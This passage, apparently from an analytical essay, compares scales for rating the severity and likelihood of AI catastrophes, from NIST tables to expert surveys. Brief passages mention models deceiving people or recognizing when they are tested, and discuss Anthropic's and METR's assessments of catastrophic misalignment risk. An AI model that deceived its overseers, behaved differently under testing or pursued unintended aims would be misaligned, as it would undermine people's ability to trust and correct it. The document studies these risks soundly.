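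The list has also grown. It keeps correlated failures, correlated bias, misuse and mis-specified goals, and now names cyberweapons, bioweapons and lethal autonomous weapons. New entries on the effects of deployed models include damage to public trust or democratic processes, the ability to cause physical harm directly, and the disruption of labor markets. Other new entries cover whether the model itself can manipulate or deceive people, pursues goals as an agent, or has "situational awareness", such as knowing that it is an AI or recognizing when someone is testing it. Recursive self-improvement is now a separate factor.

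Barrett and colleagues expect the impact to be generally greater when more of the factors are present, particularly when they could interact. They say in a note that a future version may have a scoring system based on the factors. That would turn the list into a rough scale, but the number of factors is a poor guide to the size of a disaster. A specialized tool that only designs pathogens might have just one factor, while a customer-service agent that flatters people, browses the web and pursues a badly chosen sales target has several, yet few people would think the agent more dangerous.

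The group has tested its guidance on real models, though the tests did not measure harm. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) applies the first profile to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all of which were already on the market. It uses public information to rate how fully each step of the guidance had been carried out, as High, Medium, Low or Unclear. One step was to identify whether the model could have catastrophic impacts. A High in these ratings means that the developer had done what the guidance recommends, but a reader used to H-3 could easily take it to mean a high level of harm. A separate document released with the 2025 profile repeats the exercise on newer models.

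In 2026 Nada Madkour, who co-wrote the 2025 profile, and five colleagues added a profile for AI agents, which *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) cites. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that a risk framework for agents fit established standards and extend them to autonomous behavior. It also commends the Berkeley center's risk profile for emphasizing how a system produces an outcome, which means assessors should look at how an agent plans, picks tools and changes its surroundings over a long series of actions. This is sensible advice for finding out how an agent could go wrong, but it leaves open how bad the result would be.

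### What NIST took up

NIST kept the advice the Berkeley researchers had asked it to keep. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the finished framework still recommends stopping development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present. In its July 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST changed that condition to cases where "large-scale risks could occur", which drops the word "catastrophic" but also covers risks that have yet to appear.

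NIST has not adopted the Berkeley scale. In the Playbook's guidance on Map 5.1, NIST advises organizations to establish their own scales, which can be as simple as red, amber and green or can involve simulations or econometric methods. A developer may therefore use the Berkeley scale, but NIST does not require it. The smaller request may have had more success. The February 2023 revision opens with a note for readers referred to it for impact assessment under Map 1.1 or Map 5.1, which suggests that its authors expected NIST's guidance to direct readers to it. Table H-3 still refers to "the Nation" and still defines Moderate impact as a "serious" adverse effect.

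### Finding a danger and measuring it

The main weakness of the Berkeley scale is that its factors describe causes, while H-3 rates effects. Suppose hospitals in several cities use the same AI model to set drug doses, and an error kills 200 people before anyone notices. In a second scenario, a similar error shared by the AI systems that run a national power grid causes a winter blackout that kills 200,000. Both are correlated failures in essential services. An assessor would presumably rate both Very High, with or without the factors, because each has several severe effects. The factors help the assessor think of both scenarios but don't show that the blackout is a thousand times deadlier.

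A second mismatch is that H-3 rates events, whereas several of the factors describe systems. An hour-long outage of a developer's best model is a nuisance, even though the model is general-purpose, which is a factor listed under High. The scale has no rule for deciding whether a factor matters to an event, so the assessor has to judge. The description of general-purpose systems is also very broad. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues listed BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, alongside GPT-3 and PaLM as an example of a system with substantial potential for systemic impacts. The same factor would therefore apply to BERT and to a model that could plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself.

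Defenders of the scale can reply that it was meant for screening. The authors suggest that organizations turn their guidance into triage questions, so that they pay for in-depth assessments only of the AI systems that deserve them. They expected these to be a few general-purpose systems among a great many small, narrow ones. A broad flag suits this purpose, because overlooking a catastrophe does far more harm than examining a harmless system. A hospital network with 300 AI tools could use the factors to pick out the dozen that matter without knowing which of them could kill the most people.

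The reply works much less well for a frontier AI developer whose main products are all general-purpose models. The screen flags every one of them, and the developer has to choose among the dangers of a single model. Barrett and colleagues say in both the 2022 paper and the 2025 profile that, after rating the impacts, an organization should consider estimating them in numbers, such as deaths or quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), which can reveal which scenarios would be worse by orders of magnitude. But this step is optional, and a developer that skips it will have the same rating for the dosing error and the blackout.

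## Second view: add higher levels of severity

An organization could add levels above Very High to separate the dosing error, which kills 200 people, from the blackout, which kills 200,000, and keep the rest of SP 800-30. The new levels would need numerical thresholds, in deaths, dollars or another count. The strongest phrase in the table is already "multiple severe or catastrophic effects", and if the next level were "a great many" such effects, assessors would disagree about where one ends and the other begins. A numerical threshold settles most of that disagreement. It also takes less work than a full estimate of losses, since it is easier to judge whether a blackout would kill more than 40,000 people than to estimate how many it would kill.

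### How many levels it takes

The world has about eight billion people, so the range from one death to everyone's death covers almost ten powers of ten. If each level started at 10 times as many deaths as the level below it, there would be ten levels, starting at 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 1 billion deaths. If each started at 100 times as many, there would be five, starting at 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million.

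Table H-3 also has five levels, but an organization can't just spread them across the whole range of severity, because most of its everyday risks are less severe than death and belong in the bottom three levels. If it keeps those three levels and replaces the top two, it has eight levels in the coarse version and thirteen in the fine one.

An eight-level scale would give the same rating to an accident that kills 150 people and one that kills 9,000. If the scale has thirteen levels instead, the organization has to define all of them and train its assessors to tell adjacent levels apart.

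### The six Harm Severity Levels

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses six severity levels that get wider toward the top. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to work out how likely a chain of failures is to end in disaster. The paper's four authors work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They include Richard Mallah, whose types of systemic risk the Berkeley scale uses. Each figure in the table is the lower end of its level.

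| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Reference events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash; a $20 million theft |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash; a $500 million scam |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | The September 11 attacks; Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably meant as $400 billion) | 12 million | The Iraq War; Brexit; a tariff act like Smoot-Hawley |
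| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 (probably meant as about 1 billion) | A pandemic worse than Covid-19; the Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | An Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period; a third world war |

Two of the figures look like misprints because they don't fit the other thresholds, which up to level 5 equate one death with $10 million of damage and about 300 people out of work. Hurricane Katrina, a reference event for level 3, also did far more than $40 billion of damage. An organization that copies the table should correct both figures first. Otherwise, 20,000 people losing their jobs because of an AI system would count as an Extreme harm.

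The full table has four more rows, which describe economic damage, social disruption, geopolitical effects, and environmental damage in words. Geopolitical effects range from small trade sanctions to nuclear war between major powers, and environmental damage ranges from a local chemical spill to the collapse of the global ecosystem.

The death thresholds come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Starting with 21 and multiplying by 34, 55, 89 and 144 in turn gives 714, 39,270, about 3.5 million and about 503 million. These five numbers, including the initial 21, are rounded to set the boundaries between levels. The lowest level therefore covers a 20-fold range of deaths, and the fifth a more than 140-fold range.

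Wisakanto and colleagues say the widening steps reflect how the effects of AI can cascade through society, from local incidents to threats to civilization. They also say they picked the starting point to get practical levels. Cascading effects are a good reason for a wide range, but they don't explain why the steps should grow. A better defense is that six levels are few enough to remember, and that the narrow ones are at the bottom, where assessors have plenty of real accidents for comparison. But the scale rates a pandemic that kills 4 million people and one that kills 400 million as equally Extreme.

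On this scale the dosing error is Tragic and the blackout is Devastating, two levels higher. The scale is much less useful for the ransomware attack on the benefits system, which would fall below the lowest level if nobody died and the damage came to less than $10 million. An organization with both kinds of risk would have to add these six levels above the lower part of H-3, for a total of nine levels.

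### Pairing severity with likelihood

Wisakanto and colleagues combine the severity levels with nine bands of likelihood. A band gives the chance that harm of a given severity occurs within a period the assessors choose at the start, such as one year or five. These are probabilities, unlike the likelihood scores in SP 800-30. The combination gives a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Chance within the period | Marginal | Tragic | Severe | Devastating | Extreme | Globally catastrophic |
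|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
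| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in a trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bands leave a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so an event with a chance of 1 in a billion has no row. More importantly, the risk in the last column falls more slowly than it does in SP 800-30. A globally catastrophic event still gets a 6 when its chance is below 1 in 10 million, whereas Table I-2 reduces even the worst event to Low once its likelihood is Very Low. Extra levels don't guarantee that a table orders risks correctly, because somebody still has to choose the number in each cell.

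Assessors find the likelihood of a scenario by breaking it into steps and multiplying their chances. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 2 chance that a model can design a dangerous pathogen, a 1 in 100 chance that someone then uses it to do so, and a 1 in 10 chance that the result is a pandemic that kills at least 3.5 million people. The overall chance is 1 in 2,000, which gives an Extreme harm a risk level of 6. The assessors can also enter a worse outcome of the same scenario. If one in ten of those pandemics would kill more than 500 million people, that outcome has a lower chance, 1 in 20,000, but a higher risk level, 7. With H-3, both outcomes would be Very High, so the second entry would add nothing.

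If several scenarios concern the same group of capabilities, the summary gives the highest risk level among them. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest remaining estimate. Both rules guard against underestimating a danger, but they also let one alarmed assessor with a reasonable argument set the result.

There is little published evidence on how well this works in practice. The project's website, PRA for AI, offers the method as a spreadsheet, which was an alpha version in "initial user testing" when the paper came out. Specialists from other high-risk fields reviewed drafts and liked the division of scenarios into steps and the written record of uncertainty. They also suggested that assessors do calibration exercises first. Their comments concern the design, so they don't show whether two teams assessing the same model would choose the same levels.

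### Scales for AI incidents

Other researchers have built severity scales to sort harm that AI has already done. Many of these scales start from the AI Harm Framework of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET (2023) separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly or which has no physical effect. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. The framework lists kinds of harm but has no severity levels, which CSET left to future versions.

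In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) added higher levels of severity. He built a tool that uses a language model to read reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI did harm. The model rates each case in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse, and now uses thirteen categories. Each category has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. Because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses.

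A scale for past incidents doesn't need likelihoods, but forecasters can add them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted the CSET and Mylius scales for a survey of experts about the next five years. The top level of its scale starts above 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

### A scale for national disasters

Governments face a similar problem when they compare floods with terrorist attacks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a national security assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Its five impact levels are Minor, Limited, Moderate, Significant and Catastrophic. The register sets a risk's level by its most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services,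 the economy, behavior, security, international order and the environment.

The likelihood bands are below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. These are chances over five years for accidents and natural events, and over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change faster. The same band can therefore represent different annual chances. A 5 percent chance is about 1 percent a year over five years, but about 2.5 percent a year over two. The bottom of the scale is much more useful for rare disasters than NIST's. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 0.5 percent chance over five years, which puts it in the second-lowest band here but in the lowest band in SP 800-30.

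The severity scale is less suited to extremes. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* put the Catastrophic level in the 2023 register at more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for that edition focuses on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Planners also rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. These choices suit the register's purpose of helping people prepare for emergencies, since planners may need similar stockpiles and response teams whether or not they rule out the most extreme version of a disaster.

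The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. It assesses such risks by a different method, so AI itself isn't on the matrix. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When officials rate sudden events, they have to show how AI could make them worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks. This is much like the first view's remedy of keeping the scale and adding AI factors.

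### Room above the last threshold

Any top level without an upper limit puts risks of very different size together, just as Very High does in H-3. How much it does so depends on where the level starts:

| Scale | Deaths at which the top level starts | Largest possible toll | Largest toll compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2023 edition | 1,000 | About 70 million (UK population) | 70,000 times |
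| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | About 8 billion | 8,000 times |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | 500 million | About 8 billion | 16 times |

The UK scale can give the same rating to events with very different death tolls. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, linked Covid-19 to more than 200,000 deaths in the UK, but an event that killed 1,100 people there would also have counted as Catastrophic.

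The obvious reply is to start the last level close to the highest possible toll, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. This works well if the toll counts only deaths, because it can't exceed the number of people alive. But for anyone who also counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out, extinction is far more than 16 times as severe as 500 million deaths and would need its own level.

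### Deaths, money and democracy on one scale

To put several kinds of harm on a single scale, someone must decide which amounts are equally bad. Wisakanto and colleagues set the deaths first and then looked for equivalent amounts of other harms. At most levels, their figures equate a death with $10 million. The survey's top level implies $100,000 per death, a hundredth as much. Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, would therefore be Catastrophic on the survey's scale but only Severe, the third of six levels, on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. Both rates are value judgments rather than facts about AI, and an organization that adopts either scale also adopts its rate.

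Political harm is even harder to rate. A government could use AI to watch every citizen and end free elections without killing anyone or damaging the economy. The table of Harm Severity Levels has no row for rights or democracy. The nearest row is social disruption, which covers riots, martial law and the breakdown of order, but such a government might keep order. The survey's scale does have a column for democracy, whose top level includes "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million deaths on the same level.

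Mylius avoids the problem by not claiming that levels are equivalent across categories. A 4 for privacy can be compared only with other privacy ratings, not with a 4 for physical harm. This works for a database that people search by type of harm, but a manager with one budget eventually has to compare the categories. MIT FutureTech instructed the experts in the survey to take the highest rating in any category. This makes the levels equivalent again, because a 5 for privacy then counts as much as a 5 for deaths.

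Defenders of longer scales can fairly point out that Table H-3 has the same problem. It puts "major financial loss" and loss of life together under High without specifying how large a loss counts as major. Readers can at least criticize a stated rate of $10 million per death, and an organization that thinks the rate is wrong can substitute another and see which ratings change.

### More levels than assessors can judge

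People may not be able to make the fine distinctions that a scale with six severity levels and nine bands of likelihood requires. Spot checks of Mylius's tool suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating 1 or 2 points away from the one a human would give, on a scale of only five points. Those incidents had already happened and had written reports, whereas assessors of frontier AI have to rate events that have never occurred.

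In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers estimate the severity and likelihood of harm, but they decline to propose a standard severity scale. They are wary for similar reasons, noting that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They write that people struggle to tell one low probability from another, and that different assessors may not reproduce the same risk levels. They answer that they deliberately made the bands wide and that assessors must write down their reasoning. This is a good answer for severity. Two assessors who disagree about whether an attack would kill 10,000 or 100,000 people will end up one level apart, so a reader can see how much they disagree. If both wrote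 "Very High", a reader couldn't tell from the ratings that they disagreed.

The answer is weaker for likelihood. The paper illustrates the likelihood bands with examples from dice, cards and sports, and some of these are in the wrong place. A straight flush is listed as likelier than four of a kind, although its odds are about 1 in 70,000 and those of four of a kind are about 1 in 4,000. Three double sixes in a row are placed between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the chance is 1 in 46,656. If specialists can misplace events whose odds are easy to calculate, assessors are unlikely to know whether an unprecedented AI disaster belongs at one in a million or one in 10 million. An organization can still adopt the severity levels without using all nine likelihood bands, and if it merged the lowest ones, it would lose few distinctions that its assessors could make reliably.

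## Third view: estimate losses in numbers

Instead of assigning each risk to a level on a scale, an organization could estimate the probability of each event and the size of the loss as numbers, which SP 800-30 allows. NIST says a quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment that produced them. A 20 percent chance is twice a 10 percent chance in any organization, but the scores in SP 800-30 aren't proportional, so 80 doesn't represent twice as much as 40. NIST adds that quantitative assessments best support comparing the costs and benefits of different responses.

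### Expected loss

Assessors might put the chance of the dosing error that kills 200 people at 1 in 10 each year, and the chance of the blackout that kills 200,000 at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, so it is 20 deaths a year for the error and 200 for the blackout. The blackout's expected loss is ten times as large even though the blackout is 100 times less likely.

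Expected losses can also be added. Together the two events have an expected loss of 220 deaths a year, and the sum is correct even if one event makes the other more likely, as long as nobody counts the same deaths twice.

Now suppose a backup control system would halve the chance of the blackout, preventing 100 expected deaths a year. At $10 million per death, the rate underlying most of the Harm Severity Levels, that is worth $1 billion a year, so the system would be worth buying at $300 million a year. A manager who used SP 800-30's frequency bands would see no benefit, because accidents that happen once in 1,000 years and once in 2,000 years both have a Very Low likelihood.

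### The chance of exceeding each loss

Expected loss is an average, and it can hide differences that matter. An activity that kills 200 people every year has the same expected loss as the blackout, but a government would prepare for them in very different ways. A loss exceedance curve keeps them apart. It plots, for each possible size of loss, the chance that the total loss in a year will be larger. Insurers use such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes. If the dosing error and the blackout are independent, their curve has three steps:

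| Deaths in a year | Chance of more deaths than this |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.09% |
| 200 | 0.1% |
| 200,000 | 0.01% |

The last row is the chance that both events happen in the same year. The area under the curve equals the expected loss, 220 deaths, and about nine-tenths of that area lies beyond the first 200 deaths, where the curve is never higher than 0.1 percent. In a realistic estimate, each event would have a range of possible tolls, so the curve would slope smoothly instead of falling in steps.

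### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates expected losses for nine kinds of cyberattack. The project came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, which described its general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to states that steal secrets.

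Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. To use invented figures, if 100 gangs each tried ten attacks a year, succeeded 2 percent of the time and did $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If AI raised every factor by half, the expected damage would be about five times as large.

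To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. Like Wisakanto and colleagues, they multiply the chances of the steps, each conditional on success in the step before. An attacker with an 80 percent chance at each of five steps succeeds 33 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90 percent, the attacker succeeds 59 percent of the time.

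The inputs come from several sources:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| The four factors without AI | Data from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the press, with a specialist's review of each model |
| How capable the AI is | The hardest task it can complete on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of 40 hacking tasks |
| How much AI changes each factor, for ransomware against small companies | Nine cybersecurity experts, who gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them |
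| How much AI changes each factor, across the range of scenarios | The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the role of five invented experts, with one human specialist checking for implausible values |

For each factor, the human experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The ransomware model alone required 50 such estimates from each person. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The result is a spread of opinion about the average yearly damage. A loss exceedance curve would also need to reflect how much the damage varies from year to year.

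### What the model found

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. AI that could complete every benchmark task raised it considerably further. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither unskilled nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The best systems at the time solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, but models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the first language model that could find severe software flaws automatically and in large numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The estimates for AI that completes every task are therefore probably the better guide to the present.

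The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. For the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the model's. The humans' average was also higher than the middle half of their simulated results because a minority of very pessimistic draws pulled it up. One expert estimated that AI would reduce one factor to a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

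Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". For example, in the ransomware results, the human and machine estimates were largely similar for how often an attack would work, but differed on how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do, so those are the questions to research next.

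The models are less informative about catastrophes. Murray and colleagues favored scenarios that have been common in the past, and they count only economic damage, in dollars. They acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people, but their totals would not include deaths from a blackout. The method is most reliable where AI makes a familiar crime more frequent or more profitable.

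### Likelihoods without a record

The main objection to this view is that nobody knows the likelihood of an unprecedented catastrophe, so multiplying a guessed likelihood by a death toll produces only another guess. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concedes that AI risks often lack historical precedents and that early models must rely heavily on expert judgment. It points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants.

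The nuclear precedent is only partly useful. A reactor specialist can break an accident into failures of pumps, valves and operators, many of which have happened before. But a specialist on AI-made pandemics has to guess who would try to make a pathogen, how much a future model would help and how far the disease would spread. NIST similarly warns in SP 800-30 that numbers lose much of their rigor when the values are very uncertain or when assessors bury subjective judgments in them.

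Saeri and colleagues asked experts for such judgments anyway. Their survey, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Its three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts.

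For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The upper three levels had these anchors, among others:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

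The experts did this once on the assumption that organizations and governments would add no new AI safeguards, and once on the assumption that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With them, all 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

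| Risk | Mean severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | 95% interval | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

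The intervals show how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of experts, not the range within which the true risk lies.

Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems, ranks above power centralization by mean severity but below it by chance of catastrophe. The gap is small and the intervals overlap. The two rankings can differ because mean severity treats the step from Severe to Catastrophic as equal to the step from Negligible to Minor. A risk that is certain to be Severe has a mean of 4, the same as a risk with a 75 percent chance of being Catastrophic and a 25 percent chance of being Negligible. The difference is clearer for false information, whose mean is only 0.05 below that of dangerous capabilities but whose chance of catastrophe is 8.7 percentage points lower.

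### How to read the experts' percentages

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of what the experts believe, and they warn that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the 10 percent line. The financial anchors show why, because they leave a gap between Severe and Catastrophic. In the pilot, Catastrophic began at $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they left the top of Severe at $10 billion. Each expert who imagined a $50 billion loss therefore had to decide where to put it.

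Even the higher figure is low for a catastrophe. It is less than a thousandth of annual world economic output, and Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert could reasonably have thought of mass deaths when rating weapons and of accumulated fraud when rating false information. For the same reason, multiplying 21.5 percent by a million deaths would not give an expected loss, because the survey estimates how likely harm is to exceed a threshold, not how many of those outcomes involve deaths.

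The 24 percentages also can't be combined to find the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, that chance would be about 85 percent, but the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues note that catastrophes are probably correlated and that they did not ask for the joint probability.

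The choice of experts may have raised the numbers too. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk and rate only the risks they specialize in may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) did.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but they used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. Both sets of figures could lie near the same loss exceedance curve. For instance, if the chance of exceeding a death toll were inversely proportional to the toll, a 21.5 percent chance of more than 1 million deaths would imply a 0.03 percent chance of more than 800 million, which is within the tournaments' range. Nobody has shown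 that the risk follows this pattern, and the survey's definition also includes financial losses. A researcher would have to ask both groups about the same set of death tolls to find out how much they disagree.

### How the time frame changes a rating

A probability also needs a period. If the yearly chance is constant, 21.5 percent over five years is about 4.7 percent a year, or roughly once in 21 years. An assessor who wants to enter this estimate in SP 800-30 could arrive at three different likelihood levels. The estimate already covers both the event and the harm, so the assessor can use the level as the overall likelihood and look up the risk in Table I-2, with a Very High impact:

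| How the assessor reads the estimate | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Once in about 21 years, by the frequency wording of Table G-3 | Very Low | Low |
| 4.7% a year, rounded to 5 and treated as a score | Low | Moderate |
| 21.5% over five years, treated as a score | Moderate | High |

The second and third readings are wrong because SP 800-30's scores are not probabilities. The mistake is easy to make because the scores run from 0 to 100 and the table gives no time period for them. The first reading follows the table's wording but suits only accidental dangers. For malicious acts, the assessor should use Table G-2, and would then have to choose a rating based on words such as "unlikely".

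The correct reading also has a drawback, because it would rate all 24 risks in the survey Very Low. G-3 gives that rating to any accident that happens less than once in ten years on average, which means any accident with less than about a 39 percent chance of happening within five years. By contrast, the UK's risk register states the period for each of its likelihood bands, and a 21.5 percent chance over five years falls in its second-highest band.

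### What a rating of "low" rests on

Some AI developers avoid the problem by publishing their conclusions in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low, up from "very low" in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, though the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

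Anthropic also uses words for probabilities in its argument. It claims that severe misalignment that is pervasive but undetected is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these to mean a 5 percent chance of misalignment and a 60 percent chance of mitigation gets a 2 percent chance of unmitigated misalignment. A reader who takes them to mean 1 percent and 80 percent gets 0.2 percent, a tenth as much. Both readers would still have to estimate how likely that misalignment is to cause catastrophic harm.

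METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disputed the support for the rating more than the rating itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

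A rating of "low" doesn't show why the risk is low, and the reason affects how long the rating will last. A risk that is low because the models can't do much harm could rise with the next model, while one that is low because training has given the models good aims might stay low as they improve.

METR has raised similar objections about a different danger, that AI could automate research and development and speed up progress beyond what people can manage. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this as very low in February 2026, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the models of July 2026 had been low, but thought it plausible that those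 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's test for automated research was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and the company concluded that it had not. Outsiders can examine and dispute a claim about doubling, and METR did so while accepting the word "low". A numerical estimate wouldn't have settled the dispute over misalignment, since METR could have objected to the evidence for "0.5 percent" just as it objected to the evidence for "low". But it would have shown whether the two organizations meant the same thing by "low".

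### The guess inside a rating

The best reply to the objection that likelihoods are unknown is that ratings depend on the same guesses. An assessor who chooses Very Low in Table G-3 has also estimated how often the event will happen. Anyone who knows too little to give a probability also knows too little to choose that level. A reader can challenge a stated probability but can't tell from the rating whether the assessor had in mind one chance in 20 or one in a million.

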